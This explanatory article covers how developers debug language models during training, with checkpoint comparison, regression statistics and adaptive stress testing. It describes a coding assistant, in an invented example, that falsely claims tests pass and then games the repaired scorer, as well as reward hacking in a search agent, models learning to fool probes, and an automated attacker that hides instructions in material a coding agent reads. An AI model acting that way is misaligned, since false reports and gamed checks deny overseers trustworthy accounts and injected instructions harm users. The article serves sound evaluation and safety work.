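# Debugging and failure analysis of AI models that are still being trained

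## How analysing a model in training differs from analysing a finished one

Debugging an AI model in training means finding out what the model does wrong while its developers are still building it, and using the findings to change the rest of its training. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text a word or word-piece at a time. Their behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose the data, the scoring and the training method, and an optimisation procedure sets the weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". When such a model misbehaves, the cause is usually not a faulty line of code.

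In *iNNspector*, a paper on a visual tool for inspecting neural networks, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) define debugging as identifying and fixing errors in a model's architecture, behaviour or training data, "either during training or post-training". The developer does this by repeatedly correcting their understanding of the model against its settings, scores, internal activations and outputs. Spinner and colleagues warn that an error in a neural network often has no definite connection to a source, which is the main way this work differs from debugging ordinary software. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) treats the model as a system to observe, and its remedies are better prompts and adapted data for fine-tuning or evaluation. This approach suits someone who has received a finished model and needs it to work. The techniques overlap a good deal, but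 a developer who is still training a model can also change the process that produces it.

### The stages of training

Training usually starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The result, the base model, continues text plausibly but is not yet a good assistant. In her course slides for *CS 333*, Anderson (2025) explains that this is because users have preferences about text that go beyond how common it is, and companies have preferences too. Later stages train the model to meet these preferences. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers or actions, and the training procedure shifts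 the weights towards those that scored well.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Some developers publish their checkpoints. For the open model OLMo-2-7B, these include the base, SFT, DPO and final "Instruct" versions. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used these four versions to track what changes from stage to stage.

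A rollout is one complete answer or sequence of actions from the model, and a reward is the score that a rollout earns. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, write the simplest kind as R(x, y), which is 1 if answer y solves problem x and 0 if it does not. An evaluation can use exactly the same function. Take n answers to the same problem and average their scores:

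(R(x, y₁) + R(x, y₂) + … + R(x, yₙ)) / n

This formula estimates the chance that the model solves the problem in one try. Liu and colleagues used eight answers per problem for pre-training checkpoints. The same formula can produce a reward or an evaluation score, but only RL uses the score to update the weights directly.

### One failure, two procedures

Suppose a company is training a coding assistant, and the assistant sometimes ends a job by writing "all tests pass" when it has not run the tests. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

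In a linear pipeline, the company collects its data, trains the model through all the stages, evaluates it once and releases it. The evaluation has 500 coding jobs, and the false claim turns up in 45 of them, or 9%. Analysts read the 45 transcripts and notice that most involve slow test suites. This finding is valid for the model that customers will get. The company can warn customers, add an instruction to the model's standing prompt, filter the output or hold the release back. To train the habit away, it would have to start a second project. If nobody kept the intermediate checkpoints, it may not be able to find out where the habit came from.

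In a debugging loop, the company runs the 500 jobs on checkpoints saved during training. The false claim appears in 1% of jobs after SFT and after preference training, 4% halfway through RL, and 9% at the latest checkpoint, so the team suspects RL. Someone reads rollouts from that stretch and finds that the scoring program gives credit for a report of passing tests without checking the log. The team makes the scorer check the log and resumes training from the checkpoint before the rise. When the team reruns the jobs, the false claim appears in 1% of them, but in a few jobs the model now writes one trivial test, runs it, and truthfully reports that all tests pass. The team then repeats the process for this new behaviour.

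In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks. Staff saw types of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend. Research teams also use failures to find and repair problems in training data. *Programming with Data* (2026) repairs the data in response to each benchmark failure and retrains from the same base checkpoint, while *No Second Run* (2026) uses AI agents to trace odd outputs in pilot runs back to defects in the data pipeline.

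The purely linear pipeline is somewhat idealised. In *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, a Stanford guest lecture, Huang (2025) depicts the whole field as a loop in which researchers publish a benchmark that no model can solve, new models solve it, and then someone discovers that those models fail on simple variations. That loop spans successive models, but a debugging loop takes place while a single model is still being developed, which changes what an analyst can conclude and do.

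### Findings expire

Each training step changes the model's weights, so a finding about one checkpoint may not hold for later ones, whereas a finding about a finished model holds for as long as people use that model.

Analysis tools can also go out of date as a model trains. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave models a list of pairings (this name goes with that task), then some distracting text, then a question about one pairing. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the right answer. When they fitted the probe on the base model and left it unchanged, its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during RL. The accuracy of a probe they refitted along the way fell only to 0.792. On a simple reading, about half of the first probe's drop came from the probe going out of date and the other half from a change in the model, but someone with only that probe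 would have attributed the whole drop to the model.

Some probes, however, still work after further training. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their fully trained versions, and found little loss in d′, which is roughly the distance between two classes in units of their spread. The loss was 0.10 or less in 94% of the combinations of model and layer, although the largest was 0.54. Those probes read the activations at the words of the text. At the last position before the model's answer, the same information became harder to read after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts, even with probes trained on the post-trained version. So whether an old probe still works seems to depend on what it detects and where it reads. It is safest to test the probe on each new checkpoint, using cases with known answers,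 before relying on its other results.

### A test can become a target

Testing a finished model leaves it unchanged, but a team debugging a model in training uses the test results to change it. In the invented example, the team rewrote the scorer because of the results on 500 coding jobs. If the next checkpoint does well on the same 500 jobs, the model may have stopped making false claims, or the team may have found a change that happens to work on these jobs. The more rounds of training a test has guided, the less independent it is and the less its score can prove, which matters most at release.

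The pressure is stronger when the test result is used directly to update the weights. A common worry is that a model trained to stop a probe from detecting a behaviour may learn to fool the probe and keep the behaviour. In the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), agrees that naive versions of the method fail in this way, but reports that some modified versions have worked in its experiments.

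### From what the model does to what caused it

Someone studying a finished model mostly wants to know what it gets wrong, how often and under what conditions. While a model is still being trained, analysts use these facts to work out what in the training caused the failure and what change would remove it. They can describe a failure correctly and still misidentify its cause.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a model that improved on nearly every benchmark after a further round of pre-training but lost 46.82% of its earlier score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The investigators read the model's answers and found that it often gave the correct one and then kept going, producing abnormally long responses. They traced this to the training code, which masked the loss on the end-of-text token, the marker a model uses to stop, so this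 round of training gave the model no signal about when to stop. The new data had not damaged the model's reasoning, although that was the obvious diagnosis, and adding more reasoning data would have wasted money. The paper also describes a second case, in which the data were at fault. The investigators chose the two cases because their causes differed, so the cases show that the procedure can reach either diagnosis, but not how often it reaches the right one.

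The causal question is hard partly because developers mix many datasets over several stages and rarely record which dataset produced which behaviour. Without that record, *DebugLM* (2026) argues, debugging becomes patching by trial and error. Developers can also work forwards from the training data to find behaviours that nobody thought to test. Ai2, which develops the Olmo models, describes an analysis of this kind which found that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

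### Checks compete with the run

Analysts can take their time studying a finished model. A training run occupies a large amount of hardware, so a check has to share that hardware, delay the run, or produce its results late.

The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, takes almost no extra work to obtain, but it is a poor guide to particular abilities. Liu and colleagues compared ways of predicting whether a checkpoint would solve individual problems, using a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the loss averaged 0.58, and those from their best probe averaged 0.79. Generating and scoring answers is the proper way to find out, but on a 7-billion-parameter model it took about an hour, against about three minutes for a probe. Liu and colleagues had to run the slow evaluation first to train the probe, so a probe saves time only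 when it is reused on later checkpoints. Theirs transferred reasonably well. Still, the need to save time pushes developers towards reusing old tools on a changed model, where earlier findings may no longer hold.

Checking models during training can take the largest developers considerable time and computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused RL on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it did smaller training runs and evaluations. According to SmarterX, the company's expanded monitoring would require roughly 20% of the computing power that runs the monitored models. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) asked for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and acknowledged that this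 slows releases.

Developers accept the drawbacks of analysing a model during training partly because a capable model can do damage before anyone releases it. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run, so a check could stop the run altogether.

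### Two arguments for studying training itself

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when a model behaves badly, developers ask what further fine-tuning would remove the behaviour, when they should ask why the model developed it. They compare this habit to "fix it in post", the film-maker's phrase for leaving mistakes on set to the editors. One of their examples is the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias unchanged.

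Biderman and colleagues treat a model as a snapshot of its training process, and give some evidence that the process contains information the finished model lacks. Partly trained checkpoints of a large model are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the large model will memorise. Neurons that respond to a single class of thing turned out to be left over from early training and to make the finished network worse, though researchers had once hoped to understand networks through them. Biderman and colleagues propose measuring progress by three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting a property of a model from its training set-up, intervening when a run is heading towards a bad outcome, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces the desired property.

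Developers can forecast a model's final loss well from its size and computing budget. The paper admits that they can predict much less about bias, robustness or safety. It also answers critics who think that engineering by trial and error is good enough, or that safety work can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but they blame the habit of relying on them for failures that keep coming back, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). That seems right, though a debugging team can often manage without a full theory. The imaginary team above needed only to find a rise between two checkpoints and a careless scorer. The criticism does apply to a team that patches whatever the last test turned up and never asks about causes, because that team is still fixing problems after the fact, even if it does so more often.

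Goodfire's essay uses a distinction from control theory. An open-loop system acts without measuring its effect, like a toaster on a timer; a closed-loop system measures and corrects as it goes, like a thermostat. In Goodfire's view, training is mostly open-loop. Developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up in ways they hope will work, and train again, which Goodfire calls "guess-and-check". A debugging loop that repeats once per training run still counts as open-loop on this account, because feedback arrives only between runs. Testing checkpoints shortens the delay, and Goodfire wants to shorten it further, to a single training example.

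Goodfire gives the example of a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model that trains on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire splits the weight update from the text into parts that correspond to recognisable features inside the model, so that a developer could keep the maths and reject the pirate voice. Deleting the pirate part of the update fails, because the model learns the voice another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms do work, but that its current techniques handle relatively simple behaviours.

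Goodfire has a commercial interest in the matter because it sells Silico, a platform for training and debugging models, which it advertises in *Build AI models the way you write software*. Silico costs $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with the company's technology chief. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will also analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI presents this as one of four independent assessments, but the blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it looks a lot like contract work, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found its terms the vaguest of the four. Plenty of people with nothing to sell would agree with Goodfire's description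 of training as guess-and-check, but the claim that closed-loop control will work on large models needs evidence from someone other than Goodfire.

### What the linear pipeline does better

A linear pipeline has one dataset, one sequence of stages and one set of final weights, so a second team with the same materials has a fair chance of repeating the work. A debugging loop is harder to repeat because each pass adds decisions that the team must record, such as which checkpoint it went back to, what it changed and which tests it had already looked at.

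Even researchers who only measure other people's checkpoints run into this. Ravulapalli and Chadha had to leave out one size of the Pythia models because of duplicate weights. They could not audit their own OLMo-2 results because the code behind the probes was missing from the release. They also set aside an older series of measurements because the network layer to read had been chosen based on accuracy on the test data. These are ordinary mistakes, and a team that changes the model between measurements has more chances to make them.

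A linear pipeline largely avoids mistakes of that last kind, because training is over before anyone runs the final test and the result can't influence it. If nobody has used the test to choose or change anything, and its questions haven't leaked into the training data, the score is a fair estimate of how the model does on similar questions. A team running a debugging loop has to deliberately keep a test out of the loop to get the same assurance. Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools during training and keeping a different set for the final examination, but describes this and every other solution so far as hypothetical.

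## Comparing checkpoints and telling a real change from noise

In the invented example of the coding assistant, false claims rose from 1% of jobs to 9%, which is too large a change to put down to luck. Most changes between neighbouring checkpoints are much smaller, and scores also vary when the model hasn't changed in any meaningful way. A team has to decide which dips to investigate, because investigating all of them wastes hardware on noise, while ignoring them means missing regressions, which are behaviours that have become worse since an earlier checkpoint. This problem rarely comes up in a linear pipeline, because there is only one model to evaluate.

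### What developers record, and what it leaves out

The Kempner Institute's *Debug training regressions*, a guide to one training program, lists loss, training speed and memory use among the metrics logged by default. During RL, developers also record the average reward. Benchmark scores and counts of particular behaviours take longer to obtain, so teams usually collect them only at some checkpoints.

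A model can get worse while its reward stays steady. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook of failed RL runs, describes a search agent whose reward held at 0.50 while the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma attributes this to reward hacking, which is exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score. The loss is even less informative in RL. In Verma's method, the model answers each problem several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. When every answer gets the same score, the loss is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. One run logged zero loss on 70% of its steps and learned steadily on the rest.

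Benchmarks are closer to what developers care about, but their scores depend on how the test is run. One of Verma's trained models beat its base model by 16.7 points when it answered directly, but lost to it by 23.6 points with its "thinking" mode switched on. A comparison of two checkpoints therefore needs to use the same prompts, length limits and scoring script for both. Counts of specific behaviours also miss any behaviour that nobody thought to count.

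### When the loss looks fine and the model is worse

The loss averages prediction errors over a huge number of word-pieces, most of which have little to do with any given task. It also doesn't measure whether the model picks the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.20 and the best wrong answer 0.05, and further training raises these to 0.40 and 0.50. The loss on the right answer, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, improves from 1.61 to 0.92, but the model now picks the wrong answer. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) uses the same distinction to explain the opposite case, in which the loss on unseen text rose while benchmark accuracy kept improving.

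The clearest example within a single run comes from a model of brain recordings in *LaBraM at Scale* (2026). Between two checkpoints, its loss improved from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average task score after fine-tuning fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. Another model's score in the study dropped about two points, with declines on 16 of 23 tasks, so a single bad task can't explain the drop.

For language models, some of the evidence comes from comparing runs with different settings. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small. A model with a loss of 2.6088 did noticeably worse after fine-tuning than otherwise identical models with higher losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) found a similar mismatch between loss and task performance in networks of different shapes, though the difference on tasks was slight.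 Lower loss tends to go with better results, so developers are right to watch it, but a low loss doesn't rule out problems with a checkpoint.

When benchmark scores are lower than expected despite a normal loss curve, the Kempner Institute recommends running the same evaluation on a baseline, then checking the data mix, the vocabulary, the answer settings and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The cause can also be a bug. Hugging Face had trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion word-pieces when it found that the model was doing worse than expected. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the processors sharing the work had all started from the same random seed, but each needed its own. Hugging Face had to restart the run.

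Some checkpoints can't be compared directly because they were saved at different stages of the learning rate schedule. Under one common schedule, the learning rate stays high for most of a run and drops at the end, and scores improve quickly during the drop. A checkpoint saved earlier therefore looks worse than it would after the drop. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* advises training such a checkpoint further with a falling learning rate before comparing it with one from a run whose rate fell gradually.

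### One comparison worked out in two ways

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team building the coding assistant has 500 prompts that might lead it to delete a file without asking. An earlier checkpoint fails on 20 of them (4%) and a later one on 30 (6%). Has the assistant become worse?

The familiar method treats the results as two independent samples. Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates, n the number of prompts in each sample, and p the failure rate of both samples together, here 50 out of 1,000:

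z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p) × 2/n) = 0.02 / 0.0138 ≈ 1.5

The z-score is the change divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. By convention, researchers call a change significant when z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which happens 5% of the time if nothing has really changed. A z-score at least as far from zero as the team's, which is about 1.5, occurs roughly 15% of the time by chance, so the team has no good evidence of a regression.

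But both checkpoints answered the same 500 prompts, so the team can match the results prompt by prompt:

| | Later checkpoint passes | Later checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint passes | 468 | 12 |
| Earlier checkpoint fails | 2 | 18 |

Only the 14 prompts with different results bear on which checkpoint is better. If the difference were pure luck, each of them would be as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass. With b new failures and c repaired ones:

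z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (12 − 2) / √14 ≈ 2.7

By this approximation, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided less than 1% of the time. This method is McNemar's test (1947), usually written as the square of this z-score, (b − c)² / (b + c). In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) prefer an exact calculation, which is a good idea with only 14 changes. The chance of 12 or more heads in 14 fair coin tosses is 0.65%, or 1.3% counting equally lopsided results in the other direction.

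Matching helps because a hard prompt is hard for both checkpoints, and comparing them on the same prompts removes that shared difficulty. A matched change can still be insignificant. If the same rise from 20 to 30 failures had come from 25 new failures and 15 repairs, z would be only 1.6.

Kübler and colleagues designed their version for finished models that someone has compressed or moved to other hardware, but the same arithmetic works for checkpoints. They also reran an unchanged model on the same or different hardware, with no deliberate randomness in its answers, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of the marks still flipped because of tiny rounding differences. On 500 prompts that would be about 7 to 14 flips, so the example's total of 14 is unremarkable, and the evidence for a regression is that 12 of them went the same way.

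With about 20,000 questions, the method detected a drop of 0.3 percentage points. Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by removing questions whose marks never change. On one benchmark, 5,604 of 12,032 questions got the same mark in all ten deliberately noisy runs. Removing them would suit a team short of hardware, but a model in training can change much more than a compressed one, and it may later fail questions it now always gets right.

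### Noise from answers, questions and checkpoints

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the noise in a test score into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because the test contains one set of questions when another set would have been just as good:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

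Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the prediction noise, and matching two models' results question by question usually reduces the data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models that each solve about half need to differ by 11 percentage points before an unmatched comparison is significant. With matching and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

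Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks. One run scored higher throughout. There was no meaningful difference when the results were treated as independent samples. Matching them by task gave a z-score of 1.7, and also averaging each task over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. But averaging over checkpoints blurs sudden changes, which may be what a debugging team is looking for.

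Scores also fluctuate because training keeps changing the weights. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, measured how much a 13-billion-parameter model's scores varied over the last fifth of its checkpoints. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 0.6 points out of 100 for the overall score but 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions. Answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong until late in training, and larger models were not reliably steadier. In *Signal and Noise* by Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model's scores on the science test ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 points in its final 30 checkpoints, so a one-point drop there is very weak evidence of a real change.

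Heineman and colleagues got steadier results by scoring the probability of the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. On a set of coding problems, this raised the ratio of signal (the spread between different models) to noise from 2.0 to 41.8. But the new score is a kind of loss, so it can improve while the model's answers get worse.

Scores from small tests are the least reliable. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. With 36 questions, the margin of error is about 16 points either way. Larger tests can also disagree. Two evaluations of another set-up, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave the same checkpoint scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma had not been able to reconcile them.

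### Negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the model got right before and gets wrong now. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as a share of all items:

negative flip rate = items right before and wrong now / all items

In the file-deletion example, this rate is 12/500, or 2.4%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 12/480, or 2.5%. The two rates differ more when the old model is weaker. If it got only half the items right, Sheng and Lu's rate would be double the original rate, which divides by all items.

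An unchanged average can hide many negative flips. Suppose both checkpoints had failed on 20 prompts, but the later one had repaired 15 of the earlier failures and introduced 15 new ones. The pass rate would be 96% both times and the negative flip rate 3%. McNemar's test would give a z-score of zero, because it tests only the net change. The team would have to rerun the flipped prompts several times on each checkpoint to find out which had really changed.

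In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of the Llama model the same 2,000 questions, ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher on average, but it did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, meaning that the change was larger than the randomness of the answers would explain. Comparing only one answer per question from each version missed 42% of these changes, and 25% of the changes it flagged were noise by the same standard. The evidence for hidden losses is weaker in Cacioli's other comparison, between two Qwen models, where the number of questions with worse results was no higher than shuffling the version labels could produce.

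These were separate releases, and neighbouring checkpoints should differ less. Even so, a small average gain doesn't rule out many negative flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of them in updates that improved the average less. Developers also can't easily predict which items will flip. Sheng and Lu tried signals such as the new model's confidence and the distance between the two models' outputs, and none worked best for every task and update. In one negative flip, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

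Developers can also set a limit on negative flips in advance. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) gives a model the ability to decline unanswerable questions while limiting how many of an earlier training checkpoint's correct answers the model may lose.

### Splitting results by context

A list of flipped items is most useful when the items have something in common. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) looked for such patterns in how language models learn to match verbs to subjects. They tested models of 14 million to 410 million parameters at many checkpoints, with ten seeds for each size. In a sentence such as "The athlete near the bikes is…", a model passes if it gives "is" a higher probability than "are". The nearby plural "bikes" makes this harder.

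Average accuracy changed little at first and then climbed, but splitting the results for "is" and "are" by sentence type showed three phases. At first the models preferred "is" nearly everywhere, so their accuracy was high on singular subjects and very low on plural ones. Then they began to match the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects, unless a singular noun came just before the verb, and fell sharply on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. Accuracy on every sentence type improved only later. Anyone who saw only the average in the middle phase would have missed both the steep regression and the clue that the models were using a shortcut.

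The study covers one rule of English grammar in small models and takes its sentence types from earlier psychological experiments. Useful categories are harder to choose for a system such as a coding assistant, though programming language, job length and request type are obvious places to start. Cacioli split the Llama results by subject and found that the newer version was better at economics, law and psychology but worse at physics. The same approach works on the loss. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which smooth overall curves hid abrupt gains in particular skills.

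### False alarms from many tests

Splitting the results multiplies the number of comparisons, and some will look significant by luck. Suppose a team runs 40 tests on each of 10 new checkpoints and compares every result with an older reference checkpoint. At the 5% level, if nothing has changed at all, it should expect

40 × 10 × 0.05 = 20

false alarms. They may well come in clusters. If the reference checkpoint had a lucky day on one test, all ten later checkpoints may seem worse on it.

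The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 400 comparisons, a result passes only if its probability under pure chance is below 0.0125%. The file-deletion result, at around 1%, would fail if it were one of the 400, though it is decent evidence if the team had planned that single comparison. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and aims to keep false alarms to a chosen share of the flagged changes, usually 5%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to 4,848 comparisons of single questions before and after training. Without a correction, chance could have produced up to about 240 apparent changes, but only 32 comparisons passed, all of them in coding. With 32 attempts per question at each checkpoint, the test could still have missed small real changes.

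Any such correction makes real regressions easier to miss, and a debugging team may not accept that, because missing a regression can do more harm than checking a false alarm. The team can instead use the loose 5% threshold to pick suspects and retest them on fresh prompts. About one in 20 false alarms would show up again. Another option is to run fewer tests. Kübler and colleagues add up the new failures and repairs from all benchmarks and run one matched test on the totals, which works well for a broad decline. For damage confined to one benchmark, they take the worst result and calculate how often the worst of that many results would look as bad by chance. Picking the highest-scoring of many checkpoints also selects for luck, which tends to make the chosen checkpoint look better than it is.

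### The same training with a different seed

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seed can produce different results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, but every fine-tuned model was more harmful than its base model. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation across three seeds was mostly one to three points but reached 6.9 on code.

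The matched test doesn't account for this kind of variation. It can show that one checkpoint is worse than another, which is enough when the team wants to repair that model. To learn whether a change to the data or rewards makes models worse in general, the team has to repeat the training. Even Wang's z-score of 3.5 is evidence about only two runs, because averaging over one run's checkpoints doesn't show how a run with another seed would have turned out.

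Verma gives a formula for the number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference Δ, when the scores of different seeds have a standard deviation of σ:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

If σ is 5 points, each version needs about 16 runs to detect a difference of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Few teams could train a large model that many times. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with different initial weights or data orders, and found that benchmarks which varied a lot between runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run. A team can therefore use one run to help choose steadier benchmarks, but the finding doesn't justify using the variation between checkpoints as σ in the formula, and Verma warns against doing so.

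The size of the test also affects how much scores vary between training runs. *SD-Search* (2026) trained search models with five seeds each and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions, but 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125. Its RL-trained models also varied slightly more than one trained with SFT.

The seed also affects some behaviours more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy differed more between these runs than it did with any change the study made to the data or training recipe, but all three versions reasoned entirely in Greek and at nearly the same length. A single run would have been enough to judge the language of the reasoning fairly well, but not its accuracy.

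## Stress testing a model that keeps changing

To compare checkpoints fairly, a team has to give each one the same tests. This is hard with stress tests, which developers design to make a model fail. The team usually tries to train away the failures these tests find, and the tests are then no longer a good measure of the model. A linear pipeline needs only one set of stress tests, but a debugging team has to keep producing new ones while retaining enough old ones to notice when an old failure comes back.

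### How a fixed test wears out

In the invented file-deletion example, the later checkpoint failed on 30 of 500 prompts, or 6%. Suppose the team writes a correct answer for each of the 30 and trains on them. The next checkpoint passes all 500 prompts but fails on 20 of 500 new prompts of the same kind. The model has learned to handle the 30 prompts and others very like them, so the old test shows a drop from 6% to zero when the real drop is to about 4%.

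A test can also stop being useful because its attacks are out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built an automated attacker that hides instructions in the material a coding agent reads. It trained the attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and 19.47% of its attempts on the same 40 scenarios succeeded.

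The new attacker also changed the ranking of the models. Claude Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5 (2.68% against 9.70%), but with the stronger attacker it looked slightly worse (90.93% against 86.87%). These figures include some requests that Anthropic's safeguards had passed to an older model, so they describe the whole system. Anthropic thinks the stronger attacker has an unrealistic advantage because it practises on the test scenarios, but the company will use it as its main coding benchmark.

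Tests that adapt to one model are biased against that model. Gray Swan runs competitions in which people write attacks against particular models, and those models tend to do worse on the benchmark built from the attacks because the attacks were written for them. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting benchmark scores for models that had been targets in the competitions. The same bias affects debugging when a team collects failures from one checkpoint and tests later checkpoints on them, because it makes the later checkpoints look better than the original.

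Luck adds to the effect. Suppose a checkpoint has a 20% chance of failing on each of 100 prompts. The team runs each prompt once, sees about 20 failures and saves those prompts as a stress test. If it reruns them on the same checkpoint, only about four will fail. If it reruns them only on a newer checkpoint, it could easily credit the latest training change with fixing about 16 failures that would not have recurred anyway. Rerunning the saved prompts several times on both the old and new checkpoints guards against this.

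### AdaTest's two loops

Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an early attempt at tests that keep up with the model. Crowdworkers write examples that fool a current model but wouldn't fool another person. Developers can train on the examples and submit an improved model to another round. These rounds can take months, and someone has to think up each new way of fooling the model. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) gave most of that work to a language model. Their tool, AdaTest, has an inner testing loop that finds failures and an outer debugging loop that repairs them.

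Each test in AdaTest consists of an input and an expectation about the output. For a model f that labels text as positive, neutral or negative, a test might be:

f("I am a racial minority") ≠ negative

The failure score of this test is the probability that the model assigns to "negative". The user sorts tests into topics, such as immigration or disability, and the testing loop works on one topic at a time:

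1. The user starts with a few tests, all of which the model may pass.
2. AdaTest picks about seven, favouring variety and high failure scores, and puts them in a prompt for the language model GPT-3. The highest-scoring tests tend to go last, where they influence GPT-3 most.
3. GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 more tests in the same vein.
4. AdaTest runs them on the target model and sorts them by failure score.
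5. The user reads the top few and keeps the valid ones. "I'm tired of being silenced" really is negative, for example, so a test that expects another label is wrong.
6. The tests that the user kept become examples for GPT-3 in the next round.

Each round of tests gets closer to the model's weak points. One user started with "This is not good", and the model correctly saw no chance that this was positive. A few suggestions later, the user had reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", and the model was 94% confident that this was positive.

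In the debugging loop, the user fine-tunes the target model on the tests, mixed equally with its original training data so that it doesn't forget its task. The user then has to run the testing loop again, because repairs often overcorrect. After one model had learned that neutral remarks about immigration aren't negative, it started to label "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. The user adds tests for the new failure, retrains, and repeats this until failures become hard to find. In the experiments, this took about three rounds per topic for a model that detects duplicate questions, and about four for a sentiment model. Each topic needed only around 40 to 60 tests.

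Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList, an earlier framework in which experts write tests themselves, often from templates. Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Some of these failures were in topics where the same commercial model had failed 4% and 0% of CheckList's published tests. The model labelled "I really liked this place" correctly, but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral.

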